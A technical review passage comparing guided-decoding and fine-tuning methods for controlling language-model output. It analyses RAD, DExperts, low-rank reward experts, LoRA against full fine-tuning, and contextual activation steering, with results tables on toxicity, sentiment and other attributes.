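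RAD added very little overhead to LLaMA 65B, but it also controlled that model less effectively than GPT-2 Large. At a strength of 100, it reduced the toxic rate from 21.5% to 8.1% for LLaMA 65B and from 25.7% to 0.5% for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suggest that this is because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from the ones their GPT-2 expert had learned. Troshin and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They guided LLaMA 2 13B with a RAD expert built on TinyLlama, which uses the same tokens, and the toxic rate at the same strength was 0.4%.

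But TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-2 Small. Processing 20 candidates with it takes as much computation as one pass through a model with 22 billion parameters. By Deng and Raffel's way of counting, a 13-billion-parameter base model would then need about 2.7 times its usual computation, and a 65-billion-parameter model about 1.3 times. The claim that RAD adds almost no computation to large models therefore depends on using a very small expert, and the one in their test controlled LLaMA much less well than it controlled GPT-2.

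### The original results for toxicity

The experiments in both papers steered GPT-2 Large on the same 10,000 harmless prompts. Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier methods' texts with Perspective API in 2023, so readers can see which of the 2021 results held after the classifier changed.

| Method | Toxic rate, 2021 paper | Toxic rate, 2023 paper | Perplexity, 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.7% | 11.3 |
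| PPLM | 51.8% | 24.0% | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic web pages | 36.0% | 9.3% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Quark | – | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 50 | – | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 100 | – | 0.5% | 13.7 |

The scores changed but the ranking of the 2021 methods did not, so Liu and colleagues' claim that DExperts detoxifies better than GeDi, fine-tuning and PPLM still holds. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) still lists the 2021 scores beside a newer GPT-2 baseline of 25.4%, so fine-tuning on non-toxic pages appears to make GPT-2 more toxic.

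RAD's advantage over DExperts in fluency is smaller than their perplexities of 13.1 (at β = 50) and 32.4 suggest, because the baselines differ. Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 25.5 for unsteered GPT-2, while Deng and Raffel measured 11.3, probably because Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling and Deng and Raffel chose from only 20 tokens. DExperts' perplexity is 27% above its baseline and RAD's is 15% above its own, so RAD still does better on this rough comparison.

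A later test with matched sampling supports this conclusion. Troshin and colleagues ran DExperts and their low-rank version of RAD with 20 candidates each on 1,000 prompts, and the RAD version had the better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. They credit the training objective, because RAD's expert learns to predict ratings while the DExperts models learn to imitate text. The training data may also have contributed. RAD learned from graded toxicity labels, whereas Liu and colleagues trained DExperts without the comments that only a minority of annotators had called toxic.

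The claim that RAD matches methods that retrain the base model is harder to judge for toxicity. Deng and Raffel did not rescore Quark, because it was trained on the older classifier's scores and retraining it on the new scores would have produced a different model. Quark's 3.5% therefore comes from an earlier and probably stricter version of Perspective API.

When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through its API with experts built from GPT-2, the toxic rate fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

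### The original results for sentiment

On negative prompts, RAD with 20 candidates produced up to 53.2% positive continuations, compared with 36.4% for DExperts and 46.6% for Quark. With 50 candidates it reached 63.6%, but perplexity rose from 25 to 39. Using more candidates mostly extended the trade-off between control and perplexity to higher values of both. At a perplexity of 25, RAD produced 53.2% positive continuations with 20 candidates and 52.3% with 50, and at lower perplexities 20 candidates gave better control.

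RAD was less successful when the task was to continue positive prompts negatively. With 20 candidates, it succeeded in at most 55.2% of continuations, while DExperts and GeDi both exceeded 60%. It needed 50 candidates to overtake them. Deng and Raffel claim a better trade-off than other guided-decoding methods only for negative and neutral prompts, and the results don't support a broader claim.

Their sentiment table also appears to contain a copying error. It lists a perplexity of 25.83 for DExperts when steering towards positive text, but Liu and colleagues reported 45.83. The other digits match, and 25.83 would make the steered text more fluent than the unsteered text, for which Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.28. The mistake favours DExperts, so correcting it would strengthen RAD's case. Lorandi and Belz avoided this kind of error by rerunning the systems they compared.

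### Human evaluation

Liu and colleagues had people compare DExperts with four other systems on 960 pairs of outputs from the toxicity experiment, with three raters per pair. Raters picked DExperts as the less toxic system more often than each alternative, and found it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2 even though its perplexity was 27% higher. When the task was to continue negative prompts positively, raters preferred DExperts to every baseline for sentiment, fluency and relevance. Deng and Raffel's evidence that RAD improves on DExperts comes only from automatic scores rather than human ratings.

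## Whether low-rank experts match more flexible ones

RAD runs its expert module once for every candidate token, while DExperts and GeDi score the whole vocabulary in one pass. The one-pass design is cheaper, but it restricts the scores that an expert can produce. Troshin and colleagues asked whether this restriction matters for toxicity and sentiment. They released their paper in July 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025. Their argument runs as follows:

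1. An expert's scores for all prefixes and tokens form a table, the reward matrix. A one-pass expert can only produce matrices whose rank is at most d, its hidden dimension. A per-candidate expert like RAD's has no such limit.
2. Some training data are too complicated for any matrix of rank d, so the limit could matter.
3. The training data for toxicity and sentiment fit within rank d, and RAD's expert stayed below rank d on them even though it was free to exceed it.
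4. A one-pass expert should therefore steer toxicity and sentiment about as well as RAD's.

The limits on rank are a matter of proof, but the claim about steering needed an experiment.

### The reward matrix and its rank

The reward matrix has a row for each prefix, a column for each possible next token, and the expert's score in each cell. Here is a tiny invented part of one for positive sentiment:

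| Prefix | "great" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| "The soup was" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "The beer was" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of patterns needed to build every row by scaling and adding. This matrix has rank 2 because cold beer is good and cold soup is bad, so the second row is not a multiple of the first. If it were, one pattern would be enough and the rank would be 1.

A one-pass expert turns the prefix x into a list of d numbers, h(x), and has another list of d numbers, u(v), for every token v. The score is the sum of their products:

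r(v) = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + h_d u_d

If d were 1, each row would be the same list of u values multiplied by a number specific to that row. "Great" and "cold" would have scores in the same ratio after both prefixes, so the expert could not reproduce the table above. In general, the matrix is a product R = HU, where H has d columns and U has d rows. Every row of R is a weighted sum of the d rows of U, so the rank of R cannot exceed d, a limit called the rank bottleneck. For an expert built on GPT-2 Small, d is 768, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. DExperts subtracts one such matrix from another, so its scores can have a rank of up to 2d.

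A per-candidate expert processes "The soup was cold" and "The beer was cold" as two separate texts, so it computes a new list of d numbers for each cell of the matrix instead of one list per row. Because the prefix and the token pass through the network's non-linear layers together to produce each list, the matrix need not equal a product HU, and its rank can exceed d.

### Minimal rank when most scores are missing

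Training data fill in very few cells of the reward matrix. A review that begins "The soup was cold" supplies a score for "cold" after "The soup was", but none for "great". If several training texts share a cell, its value is the weighted average of their labels. The other cells are blank, and the expert can fill them with any number.

Troshin and colleagues therefore work with the minimal rank, which is the lowest rank of any complete matrix that agrees with the known cells, either exactly or within a chosen tolerance. Blanks tend to lower it. In the example on the left, each row has only one known cell, and copying that value along the row produces a matrix of rank 1:

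```
1 ? ?        1 1 1
? 4 ?   →    4 4 4
? ? 3        3 3 3
```

If a k × k matrix of random numbers has even one missing cell, some value for that cell will almost always reduce the rank from k to k − 1 or lower.

But sometimes no choice of values helps:

```
1 ? ?
0 1 ?
0 0 1
```

The middle row has a 1 in the second column, where the bottom row has a 0, so it cannot be a multiple of the bottom row. The top row has a 1 in the first column, where both other rows have a 0, so no combination of them can produce it. The rank is therefore 3 whatever the blanks contain. Equivalently, the determinant is the product of the diagonal, which is always 1. The same pattern with n rows has a minimal rank of n.

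A rule about names can produce this pattern. Suppose an expert should reward the right last name after each first name and reject the wrong ones:

| | "Curie" | "Einstein" | "Newton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie" | 1 | ? | ? |
| "Albert" | 0 | 1 | ? |
| "Isaac" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each person needs a separate pattern, so a list of 1,024 people requires a rank of 1,024. Troshin and colleagues built both kinds of expert on GPT-2 Small and trained them on an artificial matrix of this form and size. The per-candidate expert fitted the known cells with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while the one-pass expert's error stayed above 0.0001, as expected mathematically.

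This experiment confirms that the bottleneck exists, but a one-pass expert could still steer well on such a rule, because the right name only has to score clearly higher than the wrong ones, which don't need to score exactly zero. Suppose each of the 1,024 people has a random direction in 768 dimensions, used for both the first and the last name, and the score is the dot product of the two names' directions. Every right name then scores 1, and the wrong names almost certainly all score below 0.25. At a steering strength of 10, a gap of 0.75 multiplies the odds of the right name by about 1,800. An approximate answer can therefore need far fewer dimensions than an exact one, so the rank bottleneck probably hurts steering less often than the counterexample suggests.

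### How much rank the training data need

Most long prefixes occur only once in a dataset, so their rows have a single known cell. Together, these rows add at most 1 to the minimal rank, by the copying trick above, so Troshin and colleagues left them out and fitted matrices of various ranks to the rest. Finding the exact minimal rank is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximate least-squares method. A close fit at a given rank shows that the minimal rank is no higher than that, within the fit's error.

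| Rank of fitted matrix | Mean squared error, toxicity data | Mean squared error, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every cell zero) | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

With 1 added for the omitted rows, a matrix of rank 768 fits both datasets with an error below 0.000001. A matrix of rank 256 fits them with an error below 0.001.

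They also computed the matrix of scores that RAD's per-candidate expert had learned, using growing samples of training prefixes, and found that its rank stayed below the hidden dimension for both attributes. The expert evidently did not use its extra flexibility on these data.

These measurements support the argument less than they seem to. Copying one known score along a row fits that row perfectly, but an expert that gives every candidate the same score does not steer generation. During generation, an expert has to score 20 or more candidates for each prefix, and the training data leave most of those cells blank. A low minimal rank shows that a low-rank expert can fit the known scores, but does not guarantee that it will fill in the blanks usefully.

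An average error can also hide rare exceptions. An error of 0.000034 could mean that every cell is off by about 0.006, or that one cell in 29,000 is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The rank measurement for RAD's expert can also miss them, because Troshin and colleagues used a standard software rule that leaves out relatively weak patterns. For a single-precision matrix with 50,257 columns and fewer rows, the cutoff is 0.6% of the strongest pattern's strength. A pattern that affects only a handful of phrases could easily fall below that. Troshin and colleagues acknowledge that whether certain kinds of toxicity require a high rank still needs investigation.

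Low rank may also be a general feature of language models. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examined matrices with a row for each earlier text and a column for each whole continuation. Each cell contains the log-probability that a model assigns to the continuation after the earlier text. These matrices were approximately low-rank too, and remained so as the researchers added rows and columns. The bottleneck in the output layer does not explain this. RAD's expert is a fine-tuned language model, so its low rank might come from the type of network rather than from the simplicity of toxicity or sentiment.

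### How the low-rank expert works

Troshin and colleagues built a one-pass version of RAD's expert. Its score for token v after prefix x has two parts:

r(v | x) = h(x)·w + h(x) W e(v)

The first part is a baseline for the prefix, and the second is an adjustment for the token. The token's embedding, e(v), is the vector that represents it in the pretrained model. The researchers kept the embeddings fixed and trained the vector w, the matrix W and the rest of the network. Both parts are linear in h(x), so the baseline does not raise the rank above d.

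Suppose the baseline after "The soup was" is 0.5, and the adjustments are +0.4 for "great", −0.4 for "cold" and 0 for "served". The scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The baseline has no effect during steering because it raises every candidate's score equally. It helps in training because it accounts for what the prefix already reveals about the text, so the adjustments only have to represent what each token changes.

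Many tokens almost never follow a given prefix in the training data, so without regularisation their adjustments could take any value. The researchers therefore picked a random token from the vocabulary at each position during training and penalised the square of its adjustment, which pushes the adjustments for unrelated tokens towards zero.

They trained one version of the expert on the labels of the training texts, as RAD's expert had been trained. They trained the other by distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model's scores. The teacher was the expert that Deng and Raffel had released. Its targets are consistent because it gives each opening a single score, whereas an expert trained on labels has to average the conflicting labels of texts with the same opening. But distillation requires training the flexible expert first, so it saves computation only when the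 finished expert is in use.

Ablation tests on toxicity, which remove or replace parts of the design, suggest that none of these details is critical. Without regularisation, the distilled expert reduced toxicity about as much but produced somewhat less fluent text. Removing the baseline as well had a similar effect. Replacing the linear output layer with a small non-linear network gave about the same performance, and cross-entropy loss did slightly worse than squared error.

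### Results for toxicity

Troshin and colleagues trained the toxicity experts on two million online comments from a Jigsaw competition, then used them to steer GPT-2 Large on the usual 10,000 harmless prompts. The same steering strength puts each expert at a different point on its trade-off curve, so the table pairs settings with nearly the same expected maximum toxicity. MAUVE here measures how close the steered text is to the base model's unsteered text.

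| Expert | β | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-candidate (RAD) | 30 | 0.211 | 2.4% | 11.87 | 0.96 |
| One-pass, distilled | 50 | 0.212 | 4.3% | 11.98 | 0.95 |
| One-pass, labels only | 30 | 0.218 | 2.9% | 12.02 | 0.96 |
| Per-candidate (RAD) | 200 | 0.115 | 0.2% | 14.98 | 0.84 |
| One-pass, distilled | 200 | 0.117 | 0.5% | 15.78 | 0.88 |
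| One-pass, labels only | 200 | 0.113 | 0.2% | 25.31 | 0.82 |

The distilled expert comes close to matching its teacher when both reach the same expected maximum toxicity. Their perplexities differ by 1% when that toxicity is about 0.21 and by 5% when it is about 0.115. The gap widens to 29% at the highest steering strength, where both experts damage the text. Under strong steering, the distilled expert scores slightly better on MAUVE.

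The expert trained on labels alone matches the others only under mild steering. Troshin and colleagues describe its fluency at low toxicity as "slightly worse", which understates the gap. Its perplexity is 69% higher than the per-candidate expert's in the second group of rows, and more than twice as high at the highest steering strength.

The distilled expert looks weaker than its teacher when judged by toxic rate. In the first group of rows, the two have almost the same expected maximum toxicity and perplexity, but nearly twice as many prompts led to a toxic continuation with the distilled expert. The next table compares them at equal toxic rates. A different model computed the perplexities for LLaMA 2, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

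| Base model | Toxic rate of both experts | Perplexity, one-pass distilled | Perplexity, per-candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.5% | 15.78 | 12.64 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1.0% | 25.28 | 22.62 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.4% | 36.87 | 31.25 |

At the same toxic rate, the distilled expert's perplexity is 12% to 25% higher. The student apparently learned its teacher's average behaviour better than its behaviour on the worst continuations. The rank bottleneck is probably not the cause, since the one-pass expert trained on labels has the same bottleneck but reaches a 1.4% toxic rate at a perplexity of 12.26, almost the same as the per-candidate expert's 12.09.

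The LLaMA 2 experiments used TinyLlama, with a hidden dimension of 2,048, for both kinds of expert and included only the distilled version of the one-pass expert. The two were again very close on expected maximum toxicity. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the distilled expert reached 0.148 at a perplexity of 27.6. The per-candidate expert reached 0.169 at 23.7 and 0.128 at 31.3, and a straight line between those two points passes through the distilled expert's result.

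Because Perspective API changes over time, Troshin and colleagues also rescored the texts with an open RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier, and they report the same relative results. This is broadly right for the distilled expert. On GPT-2 Large, at a perplexity of about 12.65, its toxic rate is 7.0% under the open classifier, compared with 5.2% for the per-candidate expert. Under Perspective API, the rates are 1.9% and 0.5%. The gap in percentage points is similar under both classifiers, but the ratio between the two rates is much smaller under the open one. On LLaMA 2 7B, the gap disappears. The distilled expert has a toxic rate of 9.0% at a perplexity of 25.3, which lies on the line between two of the per-candidate expert's settings.

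Under strong steering, training on labels looks worse when toxicity is measured with the open classifier, which comes from outside Jigsaw. At the highest strength, the expert trained on labels has a toxic rate of 2.9% by this measure, compared with 1.1% for each of the other two experts. Perspective API puts all three at 0.2% or less.

### Results for sentiment

For sentiment, Troshin and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards positive text. The table shows settings with nearly equal success on negative prompts.

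| Expert | β | Positive rate, negative prompts | Positive rate, neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass, distilled | 40 | 43.6% | 96.6% | 15.74 |
| Per-candidate (RAD) | 30 | 43.9% | 94.8% | 17.36 |
| One-pass, labels only | 50 | 43.2% | 95.7% | 20.11 |

The distilled expert outperforms the per-candidate expert it was distilled from. The gap grows with steering strength and is larger with 40 candidates per token than with 20. At the highest strength with 40 candidates, the distilled expert produced 61.4% positive continuations at a perplexity of 28.2, while the per-candidate expert produced 60.7% at a perplexity of 41.6.

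A low-rank copy has no obvious source of information about sentiment beyond its teacher, so the improvement probably comes from how it was trained. The most likely cause is the regularisation, which makes an expert ignore unrelated tokens and which Deng and Raffel did not use for the teacher. The comparison therefore changes both the rank limit and the regularisation, and the regularisation may offset some of the loss from the rank limit. Training a per-candidate expert with the same regularisation would separate the two effects, though that expert would have to process an extra token at each position.

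The expert trained on labels alone does worse than the per-candidate expert on negative prompts, where the method has to work against the prefix, but about as well on neutral ones. On neutral prompts, it reaches 94.6% at a perplexity of 17.1, compared with 94.8% at 17.4 for the per-candidate expert.

The sentiment results are also narrower than the toxicity results. For sentiment, Troshin and colleagues' results tables cover only steering GPT-2 Large towards positive text, with only the DistilBERT classifier. There are no human ratings for either attribute.

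### How far single words go

Toxicity may be an easy test for a low-rank expert because so much of it depends on the choice of words. If an expert scored each token without regard to the prefix, every row of the reward matrix would be identical, and the rank would be 1. Adding a different baseline for each prefix would raise the rank to 2 at most, so a limit of 768 would not constrain the expert.

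Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, offer a fairly direct test. Their method, TRACE, gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a text is non-toxic by multiplying the weights of its tokens:

P(non-toxic | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

A classifier of this kind ignores word order. If "stupid" has a weight of 0.3, it lowers the scores of "You are stupid" and "You are not stupid" equally. TRACE combines the weights with a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of word sequences that the researchers trained to imitate the base model. This model predicts which words are likely to come later, so TRACE can avoid a token that often leads to an insult even if the token itself is harmless.

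On 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, TRACE cut GPT-2 Large's toxic rate from 25.4% to 2.6%, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5. A stronger setting lowered the toxic rate to 1.6%. On Gemma 2B, the rate fell from 23% to 2%. So a classifier that ignores context, combined with a rough forecast of later words, removes about 90% of the text that Perspective API scores as toxic.

The forecast matters because weights alone would let a sentence drift towards an insult. The banned-word list that Gehman and colleagues tested could not look ahead either, and it barely reduced the toxicity rate. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predicted toxicity scores better than their product of weights did, which confirms that toxicity does not depend entirely on single words. However, single words seem to account for enough of it to get a good result on this benchmark.

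The benchmark cannot show much about implicit toxicity. A stereotype expressed in polite language contains no words with low weights, and Perspective API often misses such text too. Comparing one-pass and per-candidate experts on this kind of text, with a judge trained to recognise it, would be a much harder test.

The role-playing test in the same paper shows how hard it is to find a demanding attribute. Weng and colleagues fitted word weights for 76 characters, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs for each. For most characters, a classifier rated the outputs of steered GPT-2 Large as more in character than those obtained by prompting. In one sample, Gemma 2B plays Thor and is asked to define freedom. Its answer begins "Loki, the son of Odin, reminds of what it is to have freedom". The text is about Norse gods but does not sound like Thor answering a question. If a classifier gives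 high scores to text that contains the right names, it can end up measuring vocabulary even when the attribute should depend on context.

An attribute that depends on context does not always require a high rank. "Cold" is good for beer and bad for soup, but one extra pattern that separates cold drinks from hot food covers thousands of prefixes. The rank rises with the number of unrelated exceptions, as in the list of names. Irony, politeness or formality might need only a few dozen patterns, in which case a one-pass expert could represent them all. Other experiments give better evidence on whether it would learn them.

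### Tests on summaries and mathematics

Two months before Troshin and colleagues released their paper, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) compared the same two designs in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* and favoured per-candidate scoring. They steered a language model to write better one-sentence summaries. Their main comparison used attribution, which requires that the source article support everything in the summary. Single-word weights are of little use for this attribute because a word such as "Tuesday" may be correct for one article and wrong for another.

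Their one-pass expert was Llama 2 7B with a new output layer that produced a score for each of 32,000 tokens. The first version performed poorly. The researchers suspected rare tokens, whose weights hardly change in training and which can therefore receive arbitrary scores, and several results pointed the same way:

- The expert learned much better when its training targets used only tokens that the base model had actually sampled, instead of an average over the whole vocabulary.
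- Restricting the candidates to the base model's most likely tokens helped a great deal. The exact number made little difference up to about 2,000, after which performance declined.
- Splitting each score into a value for the prefix and an adjustment for the token, with adjustments that started at zero, gave significantly better results. Training the two parts separately gave the best results of all.

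Even the best version did not match the per-candidate expert. Han and colleagues report the same conclusions for two other qualities of a summary, conciseness and coverage of the main ideas. They present the comparison as curves without a numerical table, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to state.

This result contradicts Troshin and colleagues less than it appears to. Han and colleagues trained their one-pass expert directly on rewards and did not report trying distillation. The closest match in Troshin and colleagues' later paper is the expert trained on labels, which also fell behind. Both papers split the expert's output into a prefix value and a token adjustment in nearly the same way, but their output layers differ greatly. Han and colleagues learned a separate list of 4,096 weights for each token, about 131 million in total. Troshin and colleagues kept the pretrained embeddings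 and learned one 768 by 768 matrix, or about 590,000 weights, which all tokens share. A rare token can benefit from what the expert has learned about common tokens with similar embeddings. Together with the penalty on random tokens, this addresses the problem that Han and colleagues diagnosed.

The attribute may still explain part of the disagreement. To score "Tuesday" in one pass, the expert must infer the correct day from the article and the unfinished summary alone. A per-candidate expert receives "Tuesday" as input and can compare it with the article in every layer. This advantage comes from extra computation, so it would exist even if the reward matrix had a low rank.

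In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison on the correctness of answers to mathematics problems, an attribute that depends heavily on context. They used Llama 3.2 1B as the expert to guide Llama 3 8B on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Llama 3.1 8B on MATH (harder competition problems). The table shows the share of correct answers on validation problems after one round of training. It also includes two other changes to the method to give a sense of scale.

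| Expert | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Per-candidate | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| One-pass | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Per-candidate, squared-error loss | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| Per-candidate, second round of training | 83.5% | 68.5% |

The per-candidate expert is about one percentage point better than the one-pass design on both datasets. This difference is roughly as large as the drop from using a less suitable loss function, and smaller than the gain from a second round of training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the per-candidate expert does better because it performs more computation per token, although it has fewer parameters.

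A gap this small could be partly chance. The GSM8K validation set has about 750 problems, a tenth of the original training set, so 0.9 percentage points is about seven answers. The gap is somewhat more credible because it has the same sign on both datasets. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that a one-pass expert can handle a context-dependent attribute reasonably well than that it is worse than a more flexible one.

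Zhou and colleagues did not distil the per-candidate expert into a one-pass expert in this comparison either. Troshin and colleagues claim equal quality only for the distilled version and only on "the tasks and datasets we consider". They also warn against choosing a low-rank expert indiscriminately. The most useful next experiment would apply their distillation and regularisation to summary attribution, where the per-candidate expert stayed ahead despite every improvement Han and colleagues tried.

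## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

The one-pass experts above produce low-rank scores. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the change that training makes to a model's weights is low-rank, but this does not limit an expert trained with LoRA to producing low-rank scores.

### Low-rank weights and low-rank scores

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of its two thin matrices, B and A:

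W′ = W + sBA

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor s is fixed. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the program can add sBA to W once, and the layer then takes no more computation to run than before.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, LoRA's matrices A and B have 32,768 parameters each, so LoRA trains 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

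The product BA has a rank of at most 8, but the sum W + sBA usually has a far higher rank because W does. The expert's scores also pass through many such layers with non-linear steps in between, and a non-linear step can greatly raise the rank. For example, a table of 100 rows and 100 columns in which each cell is the row number minus the column number has a rank of 2. Replacing every negative number with zero, a common non-linear step in neural networks, raises the rank to 99.

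A one-pass expert built on GPT-2 Small can therefore produce a reward matrix of rank 768, but no higher, whether training uses LoRA at rank 8 or updates all the weights. Only experiments can show whether LoRA finds weights as good as those from full fine-tuning.

### Prompt-safety classification

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early evidence, which was mixed. LoRA's inventors reported that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, and adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining on raw text. They also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

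Such comparisons often change several things at once, so Alderete and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled one in October 2026. They fine-tuned two models of about 400 million parameters, both pretrained on the same data, to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right as text generators do. They applied LoRA at rank 16 to every linear layer, which meant training 8.1 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the total.

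The researchers ran each combination of settings with 15 random seeds, except for two slower combinations, which they ran with nine. Before the runs, they decided to call the two kinds of training equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within two percentage points of zero. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe prompts.

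| Model and output | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification layer | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Decoder, classification layer | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) |
| Decoder, writes a one-word verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) |
| Decoder, writes a verdict and a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 (−1.25 to 1.08) |
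| Encoder, classification layer, tuned learning rates | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

Full fine-tuning leads in the first three rows, but their intervals cross the two-point margin, so the test was inconclusive. The last row shows how much the comparison depended on the learning rate. The researchers first took their rates from Biderman and colleagues. When they then tried six rates for each method on separate data, LoRA's deficit on the encoder disappeared. LoRA was much more sensitive to the rate than full fine-tuning. At five times the original rate, LoRA's accuracy fell to 68.0%, while that of full fine-tuning fell only to 83.2%.

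LoRA's results on the encoder also varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points before tuning, so comparing single runs could easily have shown no gap or a gap of four points.

Changing the output from a classification layer to a written verdict made little difference. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points. The model writes the verdict first, so the reason can't influence it at test time and must have helped during training. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no benefit. Using reasons from other prompts with the same label preserved 60% of the gain, so the content mattered as well as the extra training signal. However, some of the 4.0 points may reflect a poorly tuned baseline, because halving the learning rate alone improved the verdict-only version by 1.7 points.

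Methods with similar accuracy on the main test set can differ more on other prompts. With a written verdict and the original learning rates, the LoRA decoder wrongly flagged 66% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, compared with 46% for full fine-tuning. This 20-point gap is far larger than the 2.65 points in the table, although the error rates varied a lot between seeds.

These results apply fairly directly to expert modules such as those of FUDGE and RAD, which are classifiers or rating models. They are less informative about adapting the base model, which can lose fluency and makes a decision at every token instead of one per text. An early mistake becomes part of the prefix for everything that follows.

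### Generated text

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on text generation in *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*. They trained five instruction-following models on about 10,000 GPT-4-written examples per task and tested them on CoDI-Eval, a benchmark of instructions such as writing a text with a given sentiment. Each cell gives the success rate with LoRA first and full fine-tuning second.

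| Base model | Average of six tasks | Sentiment | Sentiment and topic together | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6 / 81.5 | 91.0 / 93.7 | 73.6 / 75.6 | 90.9 / 90.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.9 / 84.8 | 92.3 / 92.4 | 75.7 / 76.4 | 90.9 / 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 / 79.5 | 90.7 / 91.8 | 71.9 / 71.7 | 91.6 / 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.1 / 82.6 | 92.4 / 88.4 | 74.8 / 71.1 | 90.6 / 90.8 |
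| Gemma 2 9B | 76.9 / 78.0 | 89.1 / 90.8 | 71.5 / 74.7 | 81.7 / 85.7 |

Zhu and colleagues say LoRA has "suboptimal control effects", but their averages for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by at most about 1.5 points, and the largest gap favours LoRA. On sentiment, full fine-tuning did better on four of the five models. On Llama 3.1 70B, it did slightly worse than no training (88.4% against 89.0%), which could be due to overfitting or an unsuitable learning rate. They report no spread across seeds, and tuning removed gaps at least as large in the safety experiment.

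Detoxification is a weak test for most of these models. Qwen2 7B already scored 90.9% before training, and Qwen2 72B fell from 93.2% to about 91% with either method. Only Gemma, which started at 72.5%, had much room to improve, and it scored four points higher with full fine-tuning than with low-rank adapters.

### Contextual steering, LoRA and ReFT

With very little training data, the choice is often between an adapter and activation steering. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared four methods that each had only ten example answers per task. Their contextual version of activation steering computes the strength from the activation h itself instead of fixing it in advance:

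h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

The method first finds the direction d from at most a few hundred prompts labelled for the concept, then trains the vector c and the number b on the example answers. Training c and b lets the steering strength change from token to token. In one demonstration, the method made one field of a structured answer negative and the next positive, which a single fixed strength could not do.

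The other two methods were LoRA and ReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations instead of the weights. Both used rank 1. The table gives averages over four models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B. Success is the average score on 50 test prompts that do not mention the target behaviour.

| | Contextual steering | Fixed-strength steering | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: refusing toxic requests | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
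| Success: positive sentiment | 87.5% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| Success: pompous vocabulary | 77.0% | 81.8% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| Success: step-by-step arithmetic | 76.0% | 42.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| Loss on other tasks when steered to refuse toxic requests | 18 points | 9 points | 26 points | 34 points |
| Loss on other tasks when steered towards arithmetic | 3 points | 8 points | 3 points | 7 points |

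Hsu and colleagues average side effects over all 11 tasks, including the target. The last two rows exclude the target because a large gain on it would hide some of the damage to the other ten.

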